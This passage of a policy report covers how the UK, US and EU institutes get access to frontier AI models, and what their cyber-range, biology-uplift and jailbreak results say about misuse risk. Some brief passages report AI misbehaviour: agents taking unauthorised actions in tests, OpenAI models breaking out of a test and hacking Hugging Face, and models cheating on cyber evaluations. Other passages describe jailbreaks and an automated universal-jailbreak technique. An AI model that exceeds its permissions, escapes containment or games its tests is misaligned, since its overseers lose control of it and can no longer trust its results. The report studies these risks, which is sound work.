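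Google DeepMind promised the most. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and exchange information on emerging security risks and on signs that AI progress is accelerating. The memorandum runs for 36 months, until about the end of 2028. It does not define "priority", which could mean that the institute gets a model before the public does, or only before other outside testers.

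All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. None specifies which version of a model the testers get, for how long, or with which safeguards switched off. A developer could therefore give the institute two days with a fully protected model without breaking a written promise. Each memorandum also allows separate binding agreements, such as a confidentiality contract, which could require the institute's staff to keep information secret without guaranteeing them access to the model.

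The memoranda are mostly about matters other than model testing. OpenAI's covers data centres and the use of its products in public services. Google's covers a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of its Gemini AI built around England's national curriculum. The same department was therefore seeking investment from these companies, considering them as suppliers and asking to test their models for danger. The Google memorandum deals with part of this overlap by providing that taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for contracts. That protects Google's commercial rivals, but not a tester who reports unfavourable findings about Gemini.

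The Anthropic memorandum offers one kind of usage data, the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use the company's models in the economy. This data is unsuitable for estimating L, which depends on records of attempted misuse.

American arrangements are voluntary as well. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, by the lawyer Whittaker, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both described their 2025 work with the two institutes as voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling several agencies to set up a voluntary testing protocol for new models. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

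Voluntary access has improved over time. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs was worried in 2024 by reports that some developers had not let the British institute test their models before release, despite agreeing to at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all letting it test their core models before release.

### Advice without a veto

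UK AISI can warn a developer or ministers that a model is dangerous, but it can't delay the release. A House of Lords debate on 16 June 2026, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), centred on this limit. One peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, including weaknesses that could let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The peer asked the government to give the institute a legal power to delay or prevent such launches.

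The minister confirmed that UK AISI had tested both models before launch, but neither confirmed nor denied the findings the peer attributed to it. She did not take up the request for a power to block. She said that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's cyber-defence agency, to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves, and that basic precautions generally make such models less effective for attackers.

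An institute without a veto can still reduce the risk of misuse. If it learns early that a model is good at hacking, the government can warn likely victims, who can fix their systems before attackers get the model. That lowers attackers' chance of success even if the developer changes nothing. The method works less well for biological weapons, because people can't be protected from a new virus as quickly as software can be patched.

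The peer's claim doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored a warning. Testers find ways around the safeguards of most models, and a developer may fix a weakness between the test and the launch, or judge that an attacker would need too much skill to exploit it. The Lords debate doesn't show which of these happened with Fable 5.

### How Washington intervened

By the time of that debate, the American government had already done what the peer wanted Britain to be able to do. The US Commerce Department had issued what Axios calls a rare directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had cut off access to both. Another peer said the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block non-US citizens from using the models. The minister said they had become unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. A third peer understood that Washington had acted because of security flaws in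 the models, and a fourth asked whether Anthropic was fixing a jailbreak that could give users of Fable 5 the hacking ability of Mythos 5. The minister declined to discuss American export controls.

Later in June, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told employees that the company would go along with the limited release but didn't want such limits to become the norm, and that it hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later.

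This request concerned a model in a formally voluntary testing scheme, but in practice it came close to a licensing requirement. The company had just seen a competitor lose two products to a government directive, so it had good reason to agree.

The restrictions also affected Britain. On 8 July the chair of a parliamentary committee said that the United States had delayed British access to certain advanced models in recent weeks. The restrictions did not last long for government testers. eWeek reported that UK AISI ran both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in hacking tests on 25–28 July.

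The Trump administration also asked developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then reversed the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The article carried a Reuters summary of a report in the Telegraph on 11 October. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented when Reuters published.

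The request would explain why Anthropic reportedly gave Mythos 5.1 to American testers but not to British ones at the start of September. It fits less well with what OpenAI did, since UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time. Either the request came after that test, or the two companies responded to it differently.

The reversal left developers free to share models with Britain again, but it gave Britain no right to receive them, and the same administration could again ask developers not to share them. An estimate of misuse risk that relies on early access to American models therefore depends on permission from both the developers and the US government.

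### How dependence could bias an estimate

A developer that controls access can lower an estimate by withholding the model that would look worst or by keeping the test short. In the first section's example, a model with a G of 0.5 adds $5 million of harm a year before safeguards. If testers with too little time measure G as 0.3, they will put the added harm at $3 million. They may correctly call this figure a minimum, but people who quote it often drop the caveat.

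Testers also want to see the next model. If an institute embarrasses a company, its next test may start later or come with fewer tools, so its staff have a reason to describe a bad result gently. They may also think about their careers. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), UK AISI has attracted excellent technical staff although it pays less than private companies. The companies most likely to offer those people a higher salary are the ones whose models they test.

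The British government has other ties to the developers. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). ARIA doesn't test models for UK AISI, so the case isn't direct evidence about the institute's results.

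There is some evidence that UK AISI doesn't flatter developers. It reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions during its July 2026 tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and it has repeatedly reported breaking the companies' safeguards. But readers can't tell from published findings what an institute softened or left out, and one that publishes a few harsh reports may still be cautious in others.

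Ministers are a separate source of bias, and its direction is harder to predict. A government would prefer a low estimate of risk if it wants AI investment, and a high one if it wants to justify new controls or a bigger security budget. It can want all of these at once, and its preference can change within months. In early June 2026 the Trump administration settled on a voluntary testing scheme, and by the end of the month it was deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6.

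The US centre has come closer to the White House since then. In November 2026 PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story citing unnamed sources, reported that the White House had asked officials at the centre to report informally to a White House office. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which is supposed to give it some distance from the White House. Informal reporting is a particular problem because it leaves few records. If the centre lowered an estimate after a conversation with the White House, an outsider would have trouble finding out about the conversation.

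In Britain, the complaint has been about accountability to Parliament. Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, wrote to UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. He said this was no way for a public institution to work with Parliament (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The institute did appear before the committee in October.

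The usual reply to worries about dependence is that an institute learns more because it can't punish anyone. Anthropic gave the institutes a list of its safeguards' known weaknesses. A company would be much more hesitant to give the same list to a body that could fine it or block its product, and would probably have its lawyers review it closely first.

Aviation offers a precedent for separating voluntary disclosure from enforcement. American pilots report their own mistakes to a scheme run by NASA instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can penalise them. The FAA set up the scheme in the 1970s and moved it to NASA because pilots didn't trust their regulator with such reports. But part of pilots' incentive to report is that the FAA waives certain penalties for those who do, so frank disclosure to a body without enforcement powers works best when a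 regulator with the power to penalise is also involved.

The reply is stronger for Britain than for the United States. Neither UK AISI nor any other British body has a veto. The US centre has no veto of its own either, but since June 2026 developers have had to assume that a worrying result could reach officials who will act on it. Even in Britain, talking to the institute is different from talking to a university, because the institute shares its understanding of the risks with national security agencies, as Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs.

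### Compulsory access in the European Union

The EU has taken the compulsory route with its AI Act, a 2024 law that gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, powers over general-purpose AI models. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, which can happen during training.

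Developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. It covers how they trained the model, what data they used and how much computing, which includes the training information that UK AISI reportedly doesn't get. For models with systemic risk, it also covers how they tested the model and what the results were. Developers of these models must also look for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Those that have signed the EU's 2025 code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each model with systemic risk, normally by the time it goes on the market.

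The AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the independent scientists who advise it. It can bring in outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026.

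| Body | Right to demand a model | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | None |
| US centre | None | None of its own, but the Commerce Department and the White House intervened in June 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Yes, with fines for refusal | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

These powers are less useful for early warning than they appear. The Act doesn't require developers to get the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, and the Office normally has to find the paperwork insufficient, or have reason to suspect a systemic risk, before it tests a model itself. UK AISI can test a model weeks before release because the developer has invited it to. The AI Office can get access without an invitation, but probably later, and a developer responding to a legal demand has little reason to supply more than the law requires. For estimating risk, the best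 arrangement might combine the EU's access to documents with the UK's early testing and weekly conversations.

Information that companies are compelled to hand over doesn't become public either. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only the data they strictly need and to keep it secure. They may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. UK AISI isn't a regulator, so it might not qualify. An official at the AI Office would therefore be a partial insider too, legally entitled to information but required to keep it confidential.

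### Should UK AISI have legal powers?

Successive British ministers have promised some form of AI legislation but have not legislated. In reply to the Commons science committee, the government promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models and said that it would put the institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim of the statutory footing was to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the government was promising a law to establish the institute, not one to force anyone to co-operate with it. Such a law could protect the institute from a minister who wanted to close or redirect it, but would do little about a developer that withheld a model. In July 2025, a minister again promised AI legislation in a written answer about compulsory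 testing (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The fullest public argument took place a year later, on 8 July 2026, in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that the institute had no power to force companies to hand over models and was therefore not testing any. Narayan replied that it was testing them. He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had pre-deployment access because of a statute, and only Britain among them had early access to the leading closed models. He credited "state capacity", meaning the expertise that makes developers want to work with the institute. He asked why Britain should swap a method that worked for one that might not, though he didn't rule out legislation.

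Maynard then complained that the institute had been unable to check whether the safeguards in the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, and that it had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was short. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. He also called Britain's ability to get the models "very tenuous". When Maynard said that Britain couldn't stop a model from being released, Narayan agreed and added that it couldn't stop capable Chinese models either.

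His claim that no statute had produced early access was fair when he made it, because the EU's enforcement powers were still more than three weeks away. It's weaker as a prediction, because there was no evidence yet of how those powers would work. The EU's experience will show whether legal powers produce earlier access, later access or only more paperwork. Maynard's examples matter more for misuse risk than whether tests happen at all. An institute that can't check the final configuration can't say much about L, and one with a short testing window will tend to understate G.

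The pressure on ministers grew over the summer. OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September Onwurah asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan replied to a similar letter from Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) went a little further and said that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", though it wouldn't rely on law alone. He compared the institute to the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833 because earlier laws against child labour had achieved little without people to enforce them. But factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills as well as the expertise he was praising.

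In November Byrne's committee, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, backed legislation. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models, of independent checks on developers' safety claims, and of any power to restrict or halt a release. The MPs praise the institute's work but point out that voluntary co-operation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with the company about a model's safety.

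Listing access and the power to stop a release as separate gaps is sensible, because Parliament could grant one without the other. If developers are frank with UK AISI because it can't block them, Parliament could give the institute a right to see models and give a different body the power to stop releases. Developers would probably still be somewhat less frank, knowing that the institute could talk to that body, but the loss would be smaller than if one body did both.

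A law would also run into problems outside Parliament's control, because the leading developers are in the United States and China. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a company might then release it there late or not at all. A statute couldn't make an American company hand over a model that the US government had told it not to share abroad, so it wouldn't have solved the problem Britain faced in September. British attackers could also get a model whose weights were published abroad, even if its developer did no business in Britain.

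Drafting a test requirement would also be difficult. It would have to specify whether it covered only the model or also an agent with tools, internet access and permission to run commands, as eWeek pointed out. Uplift depends heavily on these additions, so a law that covered only the bare model would not give the institute access to the more dangerous version of the product.

As of early December 2026, the government is still asking companies for access rather than compelling them to give it. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and set out four principles for an international agreement he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One is that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).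 Burnham told MPs that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Inspectors working inside a company could, in principle, see the usage logs, training details and internal models that UK AISI isn't known to see now. Whether they would see these depends on who employs them and whether the company can ask them to leave.

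## What do the institutes measure, and do they turn it into risk estimates?

The institutes mostly measure capability. They have also published a few results on uplift and on how hard it is to defeat a model's safeguards. Neither institute is known to have published a risk estimate. Their results bear mainly on G, the extra success a model gives an attacker, and less on L, the share of that help the safeguards let through.

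### Attacks on simulated company networks

UK AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots, then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, which test one skill at a time by having a model break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It now also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks of many computers, to test whether a model can chain dozens of steps together and recover when one fails.

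One cyber range that UK AISI uses, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025.

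Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result shows little about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint the institute later tested finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, as Yellow reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, also in three of ten. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI says hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming. If that is right, a developer can't prevent hacking ability by leaving hacking out of a model's training.

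Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88%. The improvement from three to six between the two Mythos checkpoints could therefore be luck. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it was more capable.

The Last Ones is also an easy target because it has no defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. CAISI, as the US centre was then called, worked with UK AISI to run the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the same range, and TechInformed reported one success in ten attempts.

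### Zero Energy

UK AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that it had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". Two OpenAI models beat it the first time the institute used it, as UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports. Constantin gives the times and costs:

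| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Both Astra models worked much as a security researcher would, testing their own guesses about the network and writing or fixing software when they needed it. No earlier model had done this on the institute's ranges. It matters because the designers had left no textbook flaw for a model to recognise.

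Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The models' safeguards were off, and the network had automatic security controls but no security team to notice and respond to an intruder. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the models had no passwords but effectively started from a foothold inside the network. In the next version of the range, UK AISI plans to test breaking in from outside and spreading from a foothold separately.

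Other conditions made the task harder or had an unclear effect. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up or download tools as a real attacker would. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the models' ability, since more effort could reveal more of it, but the results aren't necessarily a floor for risk. A model that always succeeds in attacking an unmonitored network may succeed much less often when someone is watching.

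### From a range score to G

A range score is the success rate of a model working alone under the range's conditions. G compares how often the same real attackers succeed against real targets with and without the model. Getting from a range score to G takes two adjustments, and each can change the answer a lot.

One is to find out how the attackers would do without AI. The estimate of 20 human hours for The Last Ones helps a little. For Zero Energy, Thesis9 notes that some news coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, of just over five hours, with five months of human work. But people spent those five months building the network, so the figure doesn't show how long they would take to break into it.

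The other adjustment is for the parts of an attack that the range omits. Suppose a ransomware crew gets into 25% of the companies it targets, takes control of the network in 40% of those, and steals and encrypts the data in 65% of the networks it controls. Its overall success rate is 6.5%, close to SaferAI's figure for ransomware against small companies. A model that always took control of the network, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the test, would raise the overall rate to about 16%, which is a G of 1.5. If defenders stopped half of those attempts to take control, the overall rate would be about 8% and G would be 0.25. In this example, adding a security team, which Zero Energy didn't include, changes G by a factor of six.

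The cost of a run affects N, the number of attempts. SaferAI assumed that a ten-person crew makes 200 attempts a year. At $168 per run, those attempts would cost about $34,000, which is little for a crew of that size. If attackers could get an unprotected model at that price, small crews could make far more attempts, and the five-factor formula would not account for the increase.

The scores can also be misleading. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability tests. A model may look more dangerous than it is if it reaches the goal by a route that exists only because of how the testers set up the exercise. Testers can catch some of this cheating by reading the transcripts, but that takes time.

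### Virus protocols written by non-experts

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, contains the institute's main public results on biology and covers models released up to October of that year. Several of the results compare models with experts. On a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%, and the best models exceeded that score by up to 60%. Models' advice on fixing failed laboratory experiments was also up to 90% better than experts' advice. These comparisons measure the models' capability, since they don't test how people with a model perform against people without one.

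UK AISI measured uplift by asking non-experts to write a protocol, a set of step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus. Some used frontier AI models and the others had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). UK AISI judges feasibility on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. It also had some AI-written protocols tried in a laboratory to check that the scores were accurate.

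It is tempting to read 4.7 as "almost five times likelier", but odds are successes divided by failures, so the two statements are close only when success is rare. The true increase depends on how well the internet group did:

| Success with the internet only | Success with AI, if the odds are 4.7 times as high | Times likelier | G for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.8% | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 2.4 |
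| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 0.6 |

Even the correct row of the table would give G only for writing the protocol, which someone still has to carry out. Active Site's novices did no better at core laboratory tasks with mid-2025 models than with the internet alone. The two studies used different tasks and probably different models, so their results don't contradict each other. The most likely explanation is that AI helps beginners a great deal with planning but much less with laboratory work. Multiplying the chance of a successful biological attack by 3.4 based on the protocol result would therefore almost certainly overstate the harm.

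UK AISI has also studied how using a model affects people's success at laboratory tasks, which is closer to what someone estimating risk needs. It said in the *Trends Report* that it aims to release more of these results. Even the full results would not include N, the number of groups trying to make a biological weapon.

### The effort needed to defeat safeguards

The *Trends Report* also compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards as the older one's. Other models had weaker protection, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The 40-fold increase is therefore evidence of how much a developer can improve its safeguards, but the average model may have improved by much less.

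OpenAI's tests gave similar results. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell about fivefold.

Neither 40 nor five can be used in the formula as the change in L, because L depends on how much effort attackers are willing to make, and that varies widely. Suppose getting past the old safeguards took 15 minutes and getting past the new ones takes ten hours. If half of would-be criminals would spend 15 minutes and one in a hundred would spend ten hours, L falls from 0.5 to 0.01. For a state hacking team willing to spend a month, L hardly changes, so the new safeguards hardly reduce the risk from that team.

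Expert effort is also an unstable measure of a safeguard's strength, because an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can share or sell it. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such tools replace expert hours with computing, so an amateur may later need only a modest sum to break a safeguard that once took a specialist days. Developers can respond by limiting how many attempts each account gets.

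### Fraud

In early 2026 UK AISI published *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a method for measuring how much text-based models can help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios. The institute describes the method as scalable, which matters because it would have to repeat the tests on each new model. The framework doesn't cover cloned voices, which the institute is studying separately with the voice company ElevenLabs.

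The framework informs G, and it could help fill a gap in the public-data models, since Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for tricking people. Fraud is probably also the kind of misuse whose risk an institute could most easily estimate. It happens constantly, so estimators can use data on N and H from police forces, banks and victim surveys instead of imagining an attack that has never occurred. They would still have to match the three scenarios to categories in the crime figures, and many victims never report the fraud.

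### The factors that stay empty

| Factor | What the institutes' results offer | What an estimator still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | The cost of a run, which affects how many attackers can afford to try | The number of attackers and how often they try |
| p, success without AI | An estimate that a human would need 20 hours for The Last Ones | Real attackers' success rate |
| G, extra success from the model | Range scores, protocol uplift, the fraud framework | Results against defended targets and for whole attacks |
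| L, share that safeguards let through | The effort experts needed | How many real attackers get through |
| H, harm per success | Nothing | The size of the damage, especially in rare disasters |

The British government knows something about N, mainly through the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. On 3 November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in vulnerabilities that software companies were finding. Frontier models had been able to take over a weakly defended network since April, so by this account the harm lagged the capability by at least half a year.

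Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. Both statements can be true, because the earlier one seems to have been about newly discovered weaknesses and the later one was about familiar ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using automated hacking tools, originally built for security testing, with cheap open models or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability and only let them attack faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at lower cost.

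In the formula's terms, N rose while G, understood as the ability to do something new, stayed about the same. Testing only for new abilities in the latest model would not have predicted this. L did not help either, because attackers can remove any safeguards on open models, and a reseller's customers don't have to pass the developer's identity checks.

The NCSC also publishes statements about likelihood, which the institute's reports of test results don't include. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors. British government analysts conventionally use that phrase for a probability of roughly 80–90%. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* includes projections up to 2028. These statements are closer to risk estimates than a range score is, because they concern what attackers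 will do. But the "highly likely" judgement gives no size for the increase and applies to AI in general, so it is of little use to a developer deciding whether to release a particular model.

### Has either institute published a risk estimate?

The institutes apparently do not turn their measurements into risk estimates. The index of posts on UK AISI's website runs from February 2024 to late October 2026, and none of the descriptions mentions a probability of misuse or an expected amount of harm. A paper could contain a figure that its summary omits, and the institute may give ministers estimates in private. Still, a published estimate of the harm from a named model would be newsworthy, and the institute would have little reason to leave it out of the description.

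The closest the institute has come to a risk estimate is an example "safety case" for safeguards against misuse, from May 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. A developer could include a risk estimate in one, but the example doesn't estimate risk for any real model. The institute has also published forecasts of a sort, but they describe trends in capability rather than risk. For example, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can do had been doubling every 4.7 months.

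UK AISI's *Trends Report* says it "should not be read as a forecast", because the tests don't capture everything that will determine the models' real-world effect.

On 20 February 2026 an MP asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in a written question, what assessment it had made of the adequacy of current risk modelling for frontier AI. Narayan's reply of 5 March, reproduced on Parallel Parliament, explains that the institute exists to deepen understanding of frontier risks, works with the national security community, and is meant to make the evaluation of AI risk more rigorous and reliable. He gave no figure and didn't say whether the modelling was adequate. Ministers often avoid the point in written answers, so this is only weak evidence that no assessment exists.

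The US centre's known results on misuse are of the same type as the British ones: scores on hacking tasks, the joint test of Kimi K3, and the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent. The centre also has no known published figure for probability or harm.

### Feeding a threshold

Developers, ministers and security agencies still use the results. The most formal use is helping decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

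Zero Energy is relevant to the second condition. UK AISI said its results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models met the Critical threshold. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra ran from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published the rating on 17 November with the model's system card (a developer's report on its model's abilities and safety). OpenAI told the Guardian it then launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk security requests and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access.

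A threshold can also lead to action before anyone is sure that a model has crossed it. Months earlier, while it was still preparing the first Astra model, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out the Critical level and had therefore scaled up testing of its safeguards and security controls. In effect, its rule was to act unless tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI's definition of Critical describes what a model can do. It doesn't specify how many attackers there are, how likely they are to succeed against real victims or how much damage they do, so ranking models by it can give a different order from ranking them by the harm they add. In the first section's example, attackers cause $10 million of harm a year without AI. A model with a G of 1.5 might well be rated Critical, but if its safeguards let through 5% of the help, it adds $750,000 a year. Another model has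 a G of only 0.3 and falls below the threshold, but its developer has published the weights, so L is 1 and it adds $3 million a year, four times as much.

A threshold still reflects a judgement about risk, which whoever defined it made once, in advance. OpenAI's staff presumably chose the two conditions because they thought models meeting them could do severe damage. But the test doesn't include that reasoning, so the institute can confirm that a model meets the definition without judging whether the threshold is in the right place.

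### Advice and repairs

Test results also reach people who can act before an attack happens. On the day UK AISI published its Zero Energy results, NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus" for all of them, but it did not estimate how much the risk had changed. UK AISI's recommendations after testing Mythos Preview were mostly basic: installing updates, controlling access, configuring systems securely and keeping logs.

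Inside government, the findings inform policy decisions and go to national security partners, according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Since the institute is part of a ministry, it can brief ministers privately, and the public record doesn't show what it tells them.

Developers use the results to repair their safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. A risk estimate may matter least for this use. An engineer can fix the vulnerability behind a working jailbreak without knowing how many criminals would have found it, although an estimate would help decide which vulnerabilities to fix first when there are many.

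### Are capability results enough to decide on?

There is a good case that capability tests are often enough to judge risk. If a test shows that a model can't help with an attack, G is zero, and so is the extra harm, however many attackers there are. In 2024, UK AISI published a template for this kind of "inability" argument about hacking. The argument worked for the models of that time, which could barely do beginner-level tasks, but it fails for any model that beats Zero Energy.

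Risk estimates also take longer to produce. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra within days of the institute's tests, while SaferAI needed two rounds of expert answers for a single ransomware scenario. An official choosing between a solid measurement in four days and a very uncertain risk estimate some weeks after the model is on sale will usually prefer the measurement.

The right action is also often the same over a wide range of risk. Whether AI adds 5% or 50% to a company's chance of being hacked, the company should install security updates and a developer should fix holes that are easy to fix. And an institute that reports only what it has measured is harder to pressure. A result like "12 runs out of 12" is hard to dispute, while a minister who disliked an estimate of $3 billion in extra losses could challenge many of its assumptions.

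These arguments work best for precautions that are easy to take and for models that are either clearly weak or newly strong. They weaken once several models pass the threshold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones within weeks of each other, and UK AISI noted that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing between the most capable models. When every leading model is rated Critical, the rating no longer helps anyone decide which needs the strictest controls. That depends on how good the safeguards are, how many people have access, and who they are.

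Precautions with large downsides are even harder to judge from test scores. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Such a limit keeps a model away from criminals, but also from many companies that could use it to find flaws in their own software. Horne credited AI with helping to find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever, and said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a single month. A strong score on a hacking test is a reason to expect a model to help defenders as well as attackers, so the score alone can't show whether the limit prevents more harm than it causes.

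Officials who impose such a limit have to compare those two amounts, even if only by instinct. A rough estimate with a wide range would at least let other people check the comparison, and it might show which missing fact matters most. For GPT-5.6, that might have been how many attackers already had an open model that was nearly as good. If many did, the limit would have delayed defenders and protected very few of their customers.

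## Does confidential access make the estimate better?

An institute with pre-deployment access learns more about G, the extra success a model gives attackers, and L, the share of that help the safeguards let through. It learns little about the number of attackers, their success without AI or the damage they do. Access therefore narrows an estimate of total harm only modestly, but it helps a lot in judging which of two models is riskier.

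### A worked example

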